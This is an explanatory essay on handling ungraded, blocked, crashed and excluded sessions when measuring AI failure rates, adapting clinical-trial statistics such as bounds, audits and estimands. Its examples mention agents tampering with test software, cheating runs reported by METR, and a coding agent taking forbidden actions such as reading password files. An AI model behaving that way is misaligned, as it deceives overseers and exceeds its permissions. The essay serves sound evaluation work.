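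White and colleagues recommend following up all patients, even those who stop treatment. If some outcomes are still missing, they recommend making the most plausible assumption about them and then testing how much the result depends on it. Follow-up is often easier for AI evaluators than for doctors, because an ungraded response is usually still in storage, while a patient who has moved away may be impossible to find.

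Intention-to-treat analysis can also understate harm. If many people assigned to a treatment never receive it, the difference between the groups shrinks. The smaller difference is a cautious estimate when researchers hope to show a benefit, but it can falsely reassure them when they are looking for harm. Murray and Hernán call intention-to-treat analysis misleading for that purpose.

Suppose a company gives half of its users a chatbot with a new browsing tool, which they use in 10 percent of sessions. The tool raises the failure rate in those sessions from 0.1 to 1.0 percent. Across all sessions, the failure rate is 0.19 percent for users with the tool and 0.10 percent for users without it. The difference of 0.09 percentage points correctly measures the effect of launching the tool for everyone, if other users browse as often as this group. But it is only a tenth of the effect in sessions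 that use the tool, and someone who browses in every session faces ten times the risk of someone without the tool.

The company needs to compare the sessions that used the tool with the sessions in the other group that would have used it. Comparing them with all sessions in the other group would be unreliable, because people who browse may ask riskier questions anyway. Web companies identify the matching sessions by recording when a visitor without a new feature reaches the point where it would have appeared. If the chatbot decides whether to browse by applying a fixed rule to the user's opening message, the company can run the same rule in both groups and compare only the sessions that meet it.

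## How far off could the rate be: bounds, tipping points and audits

An evaluator with ungraded sessions can calculate the lowest and highest rates those sessions allow, work out how bad they would have to be to change her conclusion, or read some of them.

An invented example shows how these methods differ. An operator logs 10,000 sessions. The grader gives verdicts on 9,500 of them and marks 95 as failures. The operator excludes the other 500, which have no verdict, and publishes a failure rate of 1.0 percent. The company's safety limit is 2 percent.

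### The lowest and highest possible rates

If all 500 excluded sessions were safe, 95 of 10,000 sessions failed, or 0.95 percent. If all 500 were failures, the total is 595, or 5.95 percent. These are the worst-case bounds. In the notation of the bias formula, where e is the share excluded and r_kept is the failure rate among the rest, they are

lowest rate = (1 − e) × r_kept

highest rate = (1 − e) × r_kept + e

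The bounds hold regardless of why results are missing, whether a disk failed or a grader refused to score the most dangerous responses. The distance between the bounds equals the share of sessions excluded, here 5 percentage points, so collecting more sessions doesn't narrow it.

The published 1.0 percent can be too high by at most 0.05 percentage points, but too low by as much as 4.95.

The bounds describe these 10,000 sessions. For future traffic, sampling error widens the range at both ends, to about 0.8–6.4 percent. The 2 percent limit lies inside both ranges, so the bounds alone can't show whether the chatbot meets it.

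### How bad the excluded sessions would have to be

The 2 percent limit is 200 failures in 10,000 sessions. The grader found 95, so the tipping point, at which the chatbot reaches the limit, is 105 failures among the 500 excluded sessions, or 21 percent of them.

A tipping-point analysis turns a vague worry into a specific question for someone who knows the system, such as whether one in five of the excluded sessions could have failed when one in a hundred of the others did. That is very hard to believe if a disk fault caused the gaps, but not if the grader refused to read those sessions because of what they contained.

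White and colleagues suggest that clinical trialists report how far the missing outcomes could differ from the expected ones before the interpretation changes. They want trialists to choose the analysis before seeing the unblinded data and to summarise the result in the abstract. An AI developer could do the same by printing "the limit holds unless more than 21 percent of ungraded sessions failed" next to the 1.0 percent.

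#### Using odds

Analysts often want to try several assumptions between the two extremes. The informative missingness odds ratio, from *Imputation methods for missing outcome data in meta-analysis of clinical trials* (Higgins, White and Wood, 2008), is a convenient scale for this. It is the odds of the outcome among people with missing data divided by the odds among people with recorded data.

For failures, a value of 1 means that excluded and graded sessions failed at the same rate. A value of 0 means that all the excluded sessions were safe, and as the value grows without limit, their failure rate approaches 100 percent. These two extremes are the worst-case bounds. Multiplying the odds rather than the rate also avoids impossible results. Ten times a failure rate of 20 percent would be 200 percent, but multiplying the odds by ten gives a rate of 71 percent.

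In the example, the odds of failure in the graded sessions are 95 to 9,405, or 1 to 99. If the excluded sessions had ten times those odds, 10 to 99, their failure rate would be 10/109, or 9.2 percent. That would add about 46 failures to the 95, for an overall rate of 1.41 percent.

| Odds of failure in excluded sessions, relative to graded ones | Failure rate in excluded sessions | Rate over all 10,000 |
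|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.5% | 0.98% |
| Equal | 1.0% | 1.00% |
| 5 times | 4.8% | 1.19% |
| 10 times | 9.2% | 1.41% |
| 26 times | 20.8% | 1.99% |
| 50 times | 33.6% | 2.63% |

The chatbot reaches its tipping point when the odds of failure are a little over 26 times as high among the removed sessions as among the rest. When gpt-oss-20b screened jailbreaks, the odds that a prompt was harmful were about 15 times as high among the prompts it refused as among those with a readable verdict. The same ratio here would give a failure rate of 1.6 percent. The invented cleaning filter that removed half the failures and 2 percent of the safe sessions had a ratio of 49, which would put this chatbot well over its limit. So the operator can't dismiss a ratio of 26 just because it is large, particularly if whatever removed the sessions was designed to react to danger.

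Higgins and colleagues tried the method on 17 trials of haloperidol, an antipsychotic drug, in people with schizophrenia. Two trials that together carried half the weight in the pooled result lacked outcomes for 41 and 50 percent of their patients. Among patients with known outcomes, those on haloperidol improved 1.57 times as often as those on placebo (95 percent interval, 1.28 to 1.92). The team doubled or halved the odds of improvement among the missing patients, either in the same direction for both groups or in opposite directions. The ratio ranged from 1.41 to 1.76, and the drug still looked effective each time. Only the worst case, in which every missing patient on haloperidol failed to improve and every missing patient on placebo improved, gave an interval that included a ratio of 1, meaning no benefit.

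They consider such extremes rather unlikely when many patients are missing, and recommend that experts choose a realistic range. AI graders have few experts to ask and few measured ratios, so figures like the 15 above are more useful than they would be in medicine.

An analyst can also replace the single ratio with a probability distribution. *Meta-analysis with missing data* (White and Higgins, 2009) describes software that does this when pooling trials. In the paper's example, the ratio is centred on 1, with a 95 percent chance of being between about 1/50 and 50. For the trial with 41 percent of its outcomes missing, allowing for this uncertainty widened the interval from 0.73–1.50 to 0.51–2.32.

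For the chatbot, the same distribution gives about a 5 percent chance that the rate is above 2 percent, ignoring sampling error. Centring the distribution on 10 instead of 1, with the same spread, raises the chance to 31 percent. The operator has no data for choosing between the two centres, so a report that gives either percentage should also state the assumption behind it.

Treating assumed verdicts as observed data overstates the precision of the rate. If the operator assumes that 5 of the 500 excluded sessions failed and then calculates an interval as though the grader had scored all 10,000, the interval becomes slightly narrower even though 500 of the verdicts are guesses. Higgins and colleagues reject this practice and hold that accounting for missing outcomes should never make an estimate look more precise.

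### Reading a random sample of the excluded sessions

The calculations so far all use the same 9,500 verdicts, 95 failures and 500 gaps. They show what would follow from each assumption about the gaps, but they provide no evidence for one assumption over another. An audit can provide that evidence because someone looks at what happened in the excluded sessions.

The operator has people grade a random sample of 100 of the 500 excluded sessions, and they find 12 failures. If the same share of all 500 failed, that is 60 failures, and the overall rate is 155 in 10,000, or 1.55 percent.

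The 100 sessions are only a sample. Since 12 of them were failures, the 95 percent interval for the failure rate among all 500 is about 7 to 20 percent. That means 35 to 99 failures, and an overall rate of about 1.3 to 1.9 percent. Having people read 1 percent of the log narrowed the range from 5 percentage points to about 0.6.

In the audit, excluded sessions failed about twelve times as often as graded ones, so the verdicts weren't lost at random. The odds ratio is about 13.5, which is higher than the 10 the operator might have guessed but below the 26 needed to reach the limit.

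The margin is thin, though. If the reviewers had found 14 failures instead of 12, the top of the range would have passed 2 percent. The interval also covers only the uncertainty from auditing 100 of the 500 sessions. If the operator wants a rate for next month's traffic, the 95 graded failures are also subject to chance, and including that widens the range to roughly 1.2 to 2.0 percent. With the limit this close, I expect most reviewers would ask for the other 400 sessions to be read.

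 The reading would take a few days at most and would remove the audit's sampling error entirely.

The audit's accuracy depends on its sample and its reviewers. If the operator picks the shortest transcripts, or the ones that drew complaints, the 12 percent describes only those transcripts, not all 500. The reviewers also need to use the grader's definition of a failure. If they are stricter, some of the 12 failures reflect the stricter standard, which would also have raised the published count of 95. The operator can check for this by mixing in some graded sessions, unlabelled. A random hundred of these would contain about one failure, so she should include many of the 95 known failures along with a larger random set of sessions graded safe.

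Reviewers may also be unable to grade some of the audited sessions. Suppose they can grade only 90 of the 100, and 12 of those fail. Applying worst-case bounds to the remaining 10 gives a failure rate of 12 to 22 percent in the sample and an overall rate of 1.55 to 2.05 percent, before sampling error. This range is a tenth as wide as the original bounds because the reviewers graded nine tenths of the sample.

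Requests that a provider blocked before the model answered can't be audited this way.

### Weighting and prediction

Statisticians have methods to correct for missing outcomes without an audit, using whatever the log records about each session. The earlier Zulu example used the simplest one, reweighting by language.

Suppose the log of 10,000 contains 8,000 ordinary chats and 2,000 agent runs:

| | Sessions | Graded | Failures among graded |
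|---|---|---|---|
| Chats | 8,000 | 7,900 | 47 (0.6%) |
| Agent runs | 2,000 | 1,600 | 48 (3.0%) |
| Total | 10,000 | 9,500 | 95 (1.0%) |

Agent runs fail more often than chats and are more often left without a verdict. Inverse probability weighting corrects for this by counting each graded session more heavily to represent similar ungraded ones. An agent run had an 80 percent chance of getting a verdict, so each graded run counts as 1/0.8, or 1.25 runs, and the 48 agent failures count as 60. The same calculation raises the 47 chat failures to 47.6. The corrected rate is 107.6 in 10,000, or 1.08 percent.

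The operator could instead predict the missing verdicts by assuming that ungraded agent runs failed 3.0 percent of the time and ungraded chats 0.6 percent. This again gives 1.08 percent. In real logs, with dozens of recorded variables, the two methods usually disagree because weighting relies on a model of which sessions get graded, while prediction relies on a model of which sessions fail.

Doubly robust estimation uses both models and needs only one of them to be right. It starts with the predicted failure probability for every session, graded or not. For each graded session it then adds the prediction error, divided by that session's estimated chance of being graded:

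estimate = average of [prediction + graded × (outcome − prediction) / chance of being graded]

Here "graded" is 1 for a graded session and 0 otherwise, and "outcome" is 1 for a failure and 0 for a safe session.

The small table shows why this works. Suppose a poor prediction model gives every session a 1 percent chance of failing, which predicts 100 failures. Among graded agent runs it predicts 16 failures and there were 48, an error of 32, which becomes 40 after division by 0.8. Among graded chats it predicts 79 and there were 47, an error of −32, which becomes −32.4 after weighting. Adding both weighted errors to the 100 predicted failures gives 107.6, so the correct weights make up for the bad predictions. If the predictions are right for each type of session but the weights are wrong, the errors within each type add up to zero, so weighting them does not change the estimate. If both models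 ignore the type of session, the errors of 32 and −32 cancel and the estimate goes back to 1.00 percent.

#### Missing ratings in clustered conversations

*Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (Zeng, Arbour and colleagues, 2025) studies this estimator for human ratings of AI conversations when sessions are clustered. For example, one user may send fifty similar messages, which contain less information than fifty messages from different people.

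The estimator provably still works when clusters are large, provided no cluster is too large relative to the whole dataset. The error caused by imperfect models depends on the product of the two models' errors, so it disappears if either model is right and is small if both are nearly right. The estimate's precision depends on how similar the sessions within a cluster are. If each user's sessions are all identical, precision depends on the number of users. If they are only weakly related, the estimate can be considerably more precise for the same number of users.

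One simulation used 10,000 outcomes in clusters of 100, with a true average of 5, and models that were deliberately misspecified. The table gives each method's typical error (the square root of the reported mean squared error).

| | Prediction only | Weighting only | Doubly robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models right | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Only the prediction model right | 0.24 | 1.64 | 0.24 |
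| Only the grading model right | 1.43 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Both wrong | 1.44 | 1.64 | 1.61 |

When both models were wrong (last row), the doubly robust estimate was slightly worse than prediction alone. With the same 10,000 outcomes in clusters of 10, the typical error with correct models fell from 0.24 to 0.15.

Zeng and colleagues also used a version of OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations in which people rated each message for qualities such as humour and toxicity, with 81,937 messages in 9,808 branching conversations. They hid some of the ratings, with a probability that depended on each message's text, and tried to recover the true averages. Intervals based only on the remaining ratings missed the true average for all four qualities they examined. The doubly robust estimates came closer. For humour, an interval that treated the messages as independent still missed the true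 average, but one that allowed for clustering contained it.

In a second version, the chance of losing a rating depended on the whole conversation up to that point. The correction helped for quality, humour and toxicity. Allowing for clustering made the intervals at least 10 percent wider.

The method performed well in the case it was built for, where ratings are missing at random. Zeng and colleagues ensured this condition by hiding ratings according to a rule based on text that their models could also read. The experiment can't show what happens when a grader drops a session because of something the log doesn't capture.

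#### Why the correction fails when data are missing not at random

In the chatbot example, weighting by session type implies about 13 failures among the 500 excluded sessions, whereas the audit suggested 60. Weighting raised the rate from 1.00 to 1.08 percent, only about a seventh of the way to the audit-based rate of 1.55 percent.

It fell short because the grader refused to grade the most dangerous sessions of each type, and the milder ones don't represent them. A doubly robust estimate has the same problem because both of its models use the same log. The method can correct for an error in one of its models, but not for important information missing from the log.

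Zeng and colleagues acknowledge this and point to a form of sensitivity analysis that calculates how closely an unrecorded factor would have to be related to both the missing ratings and the outcome to overturn a result. This is another kind of tipping-point analysis, and it also tests an assumption without adding evidence.

The methods also require every kind of session to have some chance of being graded, and the two Portuguese prompts that the judge always refused had none. Very small chances are a problem too. A session with a 1 in 200 chance of being graded counts as 200 sessions, so one such failure would add 2 percentage points to the rate in a log of 10,000 sessions.

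The audit is also a form of weighting. Each audited session had a 1 in 5 chance of selection, so the 12 failures count as 60. The operator knows this probability because she set it, but she has to estimate the chance that a grader returns a verdict from a log that may not record why a verdict is missing.

### Comparing two systems

The operator then runs an A/B test in which System A is the chatbot above. System B handles another 10,000 sessions, assigned at random. The grader scores 9,530 of them and marks 143 as failures (1.5 percent), so B looks worse by 0.5 percentage points.

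The worst-case bounds for B are 1.43 and 6.13 percent. To bound the difference, the operator pairs the best case for one system with the worst case for the other. B's rate minus A's could be as low as 1.43 − 5.95, or −4.52 points, and as high as 6.13 − 0.95, or 5.18 points. This range is 9.7 points wide, the sum of the shares of sessions excluded from the two systems. Bounds on a comparison are therefore wider than bounds on either rate, even though the same grader probably dropped similar sessions from both.

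#### Trimming

In 2009, the economist David Lee published a method that uses that similarity. It compares only the sessions that would have received a verdict under both systems. It requires an assumption called monotonicity, which here means that if the grader could score a session under A, it could also have scored it under B.

If that holds, the 9,500 graded sessions for A are all of the kind that would get a verdict either way. B's 9,530 contain the same kind plus about 30 extra that would have gone ungraded under A. Nobody knows which 30 they are, so the operator tries both extremes:

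- If the extra 30 were all failures, removing them leaves 113 failures in 9,500, or 1.19 percent.
- If they were all safe, removing them leaves 143 in 9,500, or 1.51 percent.

A's rate is 1.00 percent, so B is 0.19 to 0.51 points worse. The range is 0.3 points wide instead of 9.7. Sampling error adds about 0.3 points at each end, so the operator still can't rule out that the two systems are equally safe, but the missing verdicts are no longer the main source of uncertainty.

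The method works here because the two systems lost nearly the same share of sessions. If B had 9,800 graded sessions with 147 failures, also 1.5 percent, the operator would have to trim 300 sessions. All 147 failures could be among them, so the difference could lie anywhere from −1.0 to 0.55 points. When failures are rare, a 3-point gap in the share excluded makes trimming almost useless.

Information about the sessions can narrow the bounds. If the 300 extra sessions were all chats, and only 60 of B's 147 failures were in chats, trimming could remove at most 60 failures, and the lower bound would rise from −1.0 to about −0.1. Samii, Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Generalizing Trimming Bounds for Endogenously Missing Outcome Data Using Random Forests*, extend this idea to many recorded characteristics, using machine learning to find the ones that narrow the bounds.

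Monotonicity can easily be false. A grader might time out on A's long answers and refuse to grade B's more graphic ones, so each system loses sessions the other would have kept. This can happen even when both systems lose the same share of sessions. Trimming also leaves out sessions that would go ungraded under both systems, which may be the most dangerous ones.

An evaluator who sends the same prompts to both systems needs the method less. She can compare the systems on the prompts that received verdicts under both. She can also look for prompts that lost their verdict only under B, which would contradict monotonicity.

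### Limits on exclusions in education research

A reader who has only a published comparison can't audit anything, and may want a quick rule for whether the exclusions are worrying. The What Works Clearinghouse, a US Department of Education programme that rates studies of teaching methods, has used one for years. It calls lost participants attrition and looks at two numbers:

- overall attrition, the share of all assigned participants with no outcome
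- differential attrition, the gap between the two groups' shares, in percentage points

A trial has low attrition if a statistical model puts the likely bias below 0.05 standard deviations. The more participants a trial loses overall, the smaller the difference in attrition between its groups must be to meet that standard. Deke and Chiang (2017), who describe the model, say this may be the first use of empirically supported bounds on attrition bias in a federally sponsored evidence review.

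Reviewers choose between a cautious and an optimistic limit, depending on whether the programme could influence who leaves. The clearinghouse's *WWC Standards Brief for Attrition* gives an example of a trial that assigns 50 students to each of two groups and has results for 40 in one and 45 in the other. Overall attrition is 15 percent and differential attrition is 10 points. This combination exceeds the cautious limit but not the optimistic one. The cautious limit is the natural choice for AI comparisons because a model's responses can easily affect whether a grader returns a verdict.

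The clearinghouse doesn't count it as attrition when researchers drop a random subset, or drop participants for characteristics fixed before the programme began, provided the rule applies equally to both groups. Nor does it count losses from a hurricane if they affect both groups alike. Outcomes that researchers fill in still count as missing. But if researchers exclude people for something the programme may have changed, such as frequent absence in a trial meant to improve attendance, the trial is compromised however few they remove. Deleting long responses before comparing two models is this kind of exclusion.

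The percentages themselves don't work well for rare failures, because the standard deviation depends on the rate. At a failure rate of 1 percent, the permitted bias of 0.05 standard deviations is about 0.5 percentage points, which is half the rate and as large as the difference between systems A and B. At a failure rate of 0.1 percent, the permitted bias would be larger than the rate. The model is also based on how attrition and test scores were related in education trials. Attrition is probably much more closely tied to the outcome when a grader refuses dangerous text than when a student moves to another district.

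Systems A and B would pass comfortably, with 4.85 percent of sessions lost overall and a gap of 0.3 points. Yet auditing A alone raised its rate from 1.00 to 1.55 percent, which is higher than B's published rate, so a pass should not reassure anyone about rare failures. The rule is useful for spotting obviously flawed comparisons, and the clearinghouse's list of acceptable exclusions is even more useful.

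### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Critics usually object that worst-case bounds, such as 0.95 to 5.95 percent, are too wide to act on. The upper bound assumes that all 500 excluded sessions failed, which almost certainly didn't happen. White and colleagues suggest best and worst cases mainly for studies missing a small proportion of yes-or-no outcomes, and a safety log can easily be missing a larger share. WildChat's toxicity filter removed 32.5 percent of conversations, so if only the rest were checked for failures, the bounds on the failure rate across all conversations would be 32.5 percentage points apart.

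A wide range can still settle a decision. The chatbot would meet a safety limit of 6 percent whatever the missing verdicts were, and it would fail a limit of 0.9 percent even if every excluded session was safe. The operator also largely controls the width of the range, since excluding 50 sessions instead of 500 would put the bounds only half a point apart.

The complaint is fair when an evaluator has more information but stops at the bounds. The recorded reasons for missing verdicts are often enough to narrow the bounds a lot. Higgins and colleagues recommend treating each reason separately and ideally fixing the categories before anyone sees the data. In the haloperidol trials, they counted patients who left because they were getting worse as not improved, and assumed that patients lost for administrative reasons did as well as the others in their group. This raised the estimated benefit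 from 1.57 to 1.79.

Suppose the chatbot's log shows that 350 of the 500 verdicts are missing because the server that grades agent runs went down for a night, and the other 150 because the grader refused those sessions. We can reasonably assume that the 350 failed at the same 3 percent rate as other agent runs, which adds 10.5 expected failures. Only the outcomes of the 150 refused sessions are still unknown, so the bounds shrink to about 1.1 to 2.6 percent. The chatbot now reaches its limit only if 63 percent of the refused sessions failed, instead of 21 percent of all the excluded ones.

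The reasons for exclusion also help in choosing which sessions to review. If reviewers read 100 of the 150 refused sessions and 33 fail, the overall rate is between about 1.4 and 1.7 percent. This range is half as wide as the first audit's, for the same amount of reading. It assumes that the server failure was as unrelated to safety failures as it appears, so a few dozen of the 350 sessions it affected are worth reading too.

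## Rules for deciding which sessions count

An operator who decides in advance how to count each kind of interrupted session has fewer gaps to bound or audit later. Drug regulators agreed on a framework for such decisions in clinical trials in the *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), issued by ICH, the council that harmonises drug guidelines between countries. Under this framework, trialists should define their estimand before they choose a design or a method of analysis. The definition must cover the treatments, the patients, the outcome, the summary figure and how to handle intercurrent events.

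An intercurrent event happens after treatment begins and either changes what a measurement means or makes the measurement impossible. A patient may stop taking the drug, start another, or die. ICH doesn't regard these events as flaws in a trial, because they happen in ordinary practice too. Blocks, crashes and cheating are the equivalent events in an AI evaluation.

A patient who switches drugs has had an intercurrent event, while a patient whose result nobody recorded has missing data. Similarly, a provider block belongs in the estimand because it changes what happened in the session. A grader's refusal changes only what the evaluator knows about the session, so it leaves missing data to fill in. Logs should record the two separately. ICH gives the example of a patient listed as lost to follow-up who had actually stopped treatment because it wasn't working, and a log entry that reads "error"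 can conceal the real cause in the same way.

### Five ways to handle an interruption

ICH describes five strategies for intercurrent events, each suited to a different question. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000 conversations, and a filter switches 200 of them to a weaker model partway through. Failures occur in 40 of the other 800 conversations. Among the 200 switched conversations, 30 contain a failure before the switch and another 10 only after it.

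| Strategy | Question it answers here | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | How often did a user meet a failure, whichever model produced it? | 8.0% |
| Composite | How often did a conversation either fail or need a handover? | 24.0% |
| Hypothetical | How often would the first model have failed with no filter? | 7.0% to 24.0% |
| While on treatment | How often did the first model fail before any handover? | 7.0% |
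| Principal stratum | How often does it fail in conversations the filter leaves alone? | 5.0% |

An analyst who deletes the 200 handed-over conversations gets the 5.0 percent in the last row. That figure is right if the question is only about conversations the filter leaves alone, but it is too low for the other four questions.

The treatment policy strategy uses the outcome regardless of what happened along the way, and is the closest of the five strategies to intention-to-treat analysis. It can't be applied when there is no outcome, such as when a patient dies before measurement or a block with no handover leaves no answer to grade.

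In such cases the composite strategy makes the event itself part of the outcome, as either a good or a bad result. Zhu and colleagues counted a provider block as a safe result in *BioDisclose*, while METR usually counts a cheating run as a failed task. METR's two other figures for GPT-5.6 Sol use different strategies. One counts cheated passes as successes, which is the treatment policy strategy. The other discards the cheating runs, which follows the hypothetical strategy because it tries to estimate the score of a model that never cheated.

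ICH asks anyone using a hypothetical strategy to specify the scenario. "If the patient does not take additional medication" could mean that no such medication exists or that this patient doesn't need it. "Without the filter" is just as vague, because it could mean that a customer runs the model with the filter switched off or that an attacker words each request to get past the filter. The model may well behave differently in these two cases.

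The "while on treatment" strategy suits crashes. It counts what an agent did before its sandbox failed. It can mislead when crashes come earlier in one group than in the other, because an agent that crashes after five minutes has had less time to misbehave than one that crashes after fifty.

In a comparison of two systems, the principal stratum would be the prompts that neither system's filter would block. ICH distinguishes comparing the systems on this stratum from comparing the sessions that each filter let through, which may be two quite different sets. Clinical trialists can rarely identify the stratum because each patient usually gets only one treatment. An AI evaluator can send every prompt to both systems and see which ones pass both filters, although a prompt that passes a filter once may not pass it again.

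An evaluation can use different strategies for different events. For some strategies, ICH recommends publishing a second number alongside the main result, such as the share of patients who needed extra medication or the share who belong to the principal stratum. The equivalent for a safety rate is the share of sessions that ended in a block.

### Estimands for machine learning

Binette and Reiter (2024), in *Improving the Validity and Practical Usefulness of AI/ML Evaluations*, adapt this framework to machine learning. Their estimand consists of the population that a score should describe, how evaluators obtain and handle the data, the metric they apply to each item, and how they summarise the results. They want evaluators to state these choices up front rather than in footnotes and caveats.

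In one of Binette and Reiter's examples, two programs grouped 400 photographs of 40 people by person. On the full set, program A scored 0.87 and program B scored 0.73. But on the photographs of only 10 randomly chosen people, B scored higher than A 66 percent of the time.

The score was skewed, even though the 10 people were a random sample and nobody had deleted a bad result, because it depends on pairs of photographs. Choosing 10 people keeps a quarter of the pairs that show the same person (450 of 1,800) but only 6 percent of the pairs that show two different people (4,500 of 78,000). The small set therefore leaves out most of the chances to mistake one person for another, which makes a program that often makes that mistake look better than it is.

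The mix of questions can decide a ranking in the same way. In a test of following formatting instructions, Llama 2 7B correctly answered 88 percent of easy questions and 36 percent of hard ones, while Mistral 7B correctly answered 80 and 45 percent. With equal numbers of easy and hard questions, Mistral leads by half a percentage point. If a random fifth of the hard questions were missing, Llama would lead by about the same margin.

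Binette and Reiter include the handling of missing and inconsistent labels in the estimand, while the ICH drug guideline leaves missing data to the analysis. They want these choices disclosed because they affect what a score means. But the difference matters a great deal for safety rates, because under their version an evaluator could define her estimand as the failure rate among sessions that her grader can score, and then no verdict would ever be missing. ICH guards against this by insisting that trialists start from the clinical question and not let the available data or method determine the estimand.

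### Do estimands weaken intention-to-treat analysis?

Fleming, Carroll and colleagues (2025) argue in *A Perspective on the Appropriate Implementation of ICH E9(R1) Addendum Strategies* that the framework has given trialists respectable names for exclusions they already made. Three of the seven authors work at the FDA. The paper quotes the plans of six trials. One plan would count events only if they occurred during treatment or within 30 days of stopping, much like the seven-day rule in the Anturane trial.

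In a trial of the diabetes drug exenatide, patients who stopped their assigned treatment had major heart problems over the next 30 days at roughly 5 to 10 times the rate of patients who stayed on it. An analysis that stopped counting when treatment stopped would have missed those events.

Fleming and colleagues also imagine a drug that harms only frail patients, who make up a quarter of the trial and quit as soon as they feel worse. A while-on-treatment analysis compares mostly vigorous people on the drug with a mixture of frail and vigorous people in the control group, so the harm doesn't show in the results. Similarly, an AI agent that tends to crash on the tasks where it misbehaves would look safer than it is if crashed sessions were excluded.

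They want the main analysis to use the treatment policy strategy for most events, and the composite strategy for events, such as death, that are themselves bad outcomes. The other strategies could support the main result but should rarely replace it.

*Commentary on Fleming et al* (2025), a direct reply, points to a weakness of treatment policy. If a patient gives up on a useless drug and recovers on a different one, the analysis credits the recovery to the useless drug. The handover example has the same problem. Its 8.0 percent figure describes the product fairly but is a poor guide to the first model, because a weaker model wrote some of the answers.

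The two camps disagree less about deleting data. *Different Clinical Questions Need Different Estimands* argues that important questions lie outside both intention-to-treat and per-protocol analysis, but it describes the usual per-protocol analysis, which removes people whose outcomes are on record, as a known source of bias. Fleming and colleagues complain that many analyses labelled "hypothetical" or "principal stratum" amount to the same kind of removal. Neither side offers an evaluator much support for dropping sessions after seeing how they went.

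Part of the dispute doesn't carry over to AI. The main concern of Fleming and colleagues is protecting random assignment, and a safety rate for a single system involves none. Their other concern, that a figure may describe circumstances few patients will ever be in, applies fully to a rate calculated from trouble-free sessions.

Trialists seldom state which strategy they chose. *Evaluating how clear the questions being investigated in randomised trials are* found at least one intercurrent event in 95 percent of trials, but the reviewers could work out how trialists had handled such events in only 125 trials, about half. Trialists stated the strategy in only 4 of those 125, and the reviewers had to infer it in the rest. Of 24 trials with deaths, 19 in effect estimated what would have happened if nobody had died.

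Two trials can both be called "intention-to-treat" and still estimate different things. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects* compares two trials that keep every patient in the assigned group. One keeps measuring patients after they stop treatment. The other stops measuring them and fills in what their results might have been had they stayed on treatment.

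### Seven rules

The rules below combine the trial methods and AI evidence covered so far, and no standards body has adopted them as a set. They are for evaluations that measure how often a deployed system fails, and each has a drawback.

1. Fix the denominator when a session starts. In a test, this is the moment the evaluator assigns a task to a system. In live use, it is the moment a request arrives, before any filter acts on it. Nothing the system does later can then change the number of sessions. The operator has to log requests that her filter turns away, and bots and one-word greetings stay in the count, so she also needs to publish separate rates by type of use.

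2. Exclude a session only for a fact that was settled before the system acted, and give the decision to someone who can't see the result. Duplicate prompts and staff test accounts meet this condition. Some broken tasks come to light only when a system attempts them, which makes the rule awkward to follow. A reviewer should then judge the task from its text alone and remove it for every system in the comparison. A pilot run on separate tasks catches many of these faults early.

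3. Count a block as an outcome of the deployed system. If nothing harmful reached the user first, the session was safe. Because this rewards a filter that blocks everything, the evaluator should also publish the number of blocks and test how often the filter stops harmless requests.

4. Rerun crashed sessions up to a limit set in advance, and keep the log of every attempt. Without a limit, an evaluator can keep trying until she gets a result she likes. If the log shows an unsafe act before the crash, the session is a failure and needs no rerun. Starting again from the beginning gives the agent an extra chance to fail, which slightly inflates the rate. Resuming from a saved state avoids this where the software allows it.

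5. Send ungraded sessions to a second grader, and then to a person if the second grader also gives no verdict. The response usually still exists, so the evaluator can learn the outcome and doesn't have to assume it. Reading takes time, and a second language model may refuse the same material as the first. As in an audit, the new grader should also score some sessions that already have a verdict.

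6. Count confirmed misbehaviour as an outcome, even when it spoils the test. An agent that breaks into the grading software has done something that a safety rate should record. Flags are sometimes wrong, so a person has to confirm them. Many also mark something harmless. Fleming and colleagues object to counting a stopped treatment as a bad outcome, because the patient may still have benefited from it. A remark that a scenario looks like a test is a similar case, since it hurts nobody. The evaluator should keep that session, count what the model went on to do, and report how often such remarks occurred.

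7. Publish the number of sessions excluded for each reason, with worst-case bounds. Readers who disagree with a decision can then reverse it. The headline becomes a range, though, and a developer who publishes a range will look worse than a competitor who publishes only the lower end.

### The rules applied to one evaluation

Suppose a company tests a coding agent on tasks that offer a tempting but forbidden action, such as reading a password file. The estimand is the share of assigned tasks on which the agent, running behind its usual filter, would take a forbidden action if the equipment always worked. A block by the filter is therefore part of the system under test, whereas the estimand is defined as if crashes did not happen.

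The company writes 2,050 tasks. Two reviewers who see only the tasks remove 50 in which the forbidden action is impossible, and the agent starts the remaining 2,000. Crashed tasks get up to two reruns. The table is modelled on the diagrams in trial reports that follow patients from assignment to analysis.

| What happened | Sessions | Failures | Safe | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finished and scored by the automatic grader | 1,700 | 51 | 1,649 | 0 |
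| Blocked by the provider's filter | 140 | 2 | 138 | 0 |
| Crashed after a forbidden action | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Crashed, then finished on a rerun | 44 | 2 | 42 | 0 |
| Crashed on all three attempts | 12 | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Tampered with the test software | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Ungraded at first, then read by a person | 80 | 12 | 60 | 8 |
| All sessions started | 2,000 | 91 | 1,889 | 20 |

Of the company's 2,000 sessions, 1,980 have a verdict and 20 are unresolved. The agent's failure rate is between 4.55 percent (91 of 2,000), if none of the unresolved sessions failed, and 5.55 percent (111 of 2,000), if all of them did. If the company's limit is 5 percent, the agent reaches it once 9 of the 20 turn out to be failures.

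A team that kept only the trouble-free sessions in the first row would have reported 51 failures in 1,700, or 3.0 percent. Each exclusion would have seemed reasonable, but together they would have left out 40 of the 91 known failures, 20 of them from runs in which the agent tampered with the test.

The exclusions don't all move the failure rate in the same direction. Leaving out only the blocked sessions would have raised the lower figure to 4.8 percent, because few of them contained a failure. Leaving out the sessions that people read had the opposite effect, because 12 of the 72 that received a verdict contained failures.

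Some readers may put tampering with test software in a separate category. Counting those 20 sessions as safe gives a range of 3.55 to 4.55 percent, entirely under the limit. The company's verdict on its agent therefore depends on whether it defines such tampering as unsafe.

### What existing standards cover

CONSORT 2025, the current guideline for reporting randomised trials, doesn't require trial reports to state an estimand. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, some researchers wanted the guideline to include estimands, but the proposal didn't reach consensus. The paper describes them in a box for trialists who choose to use them.

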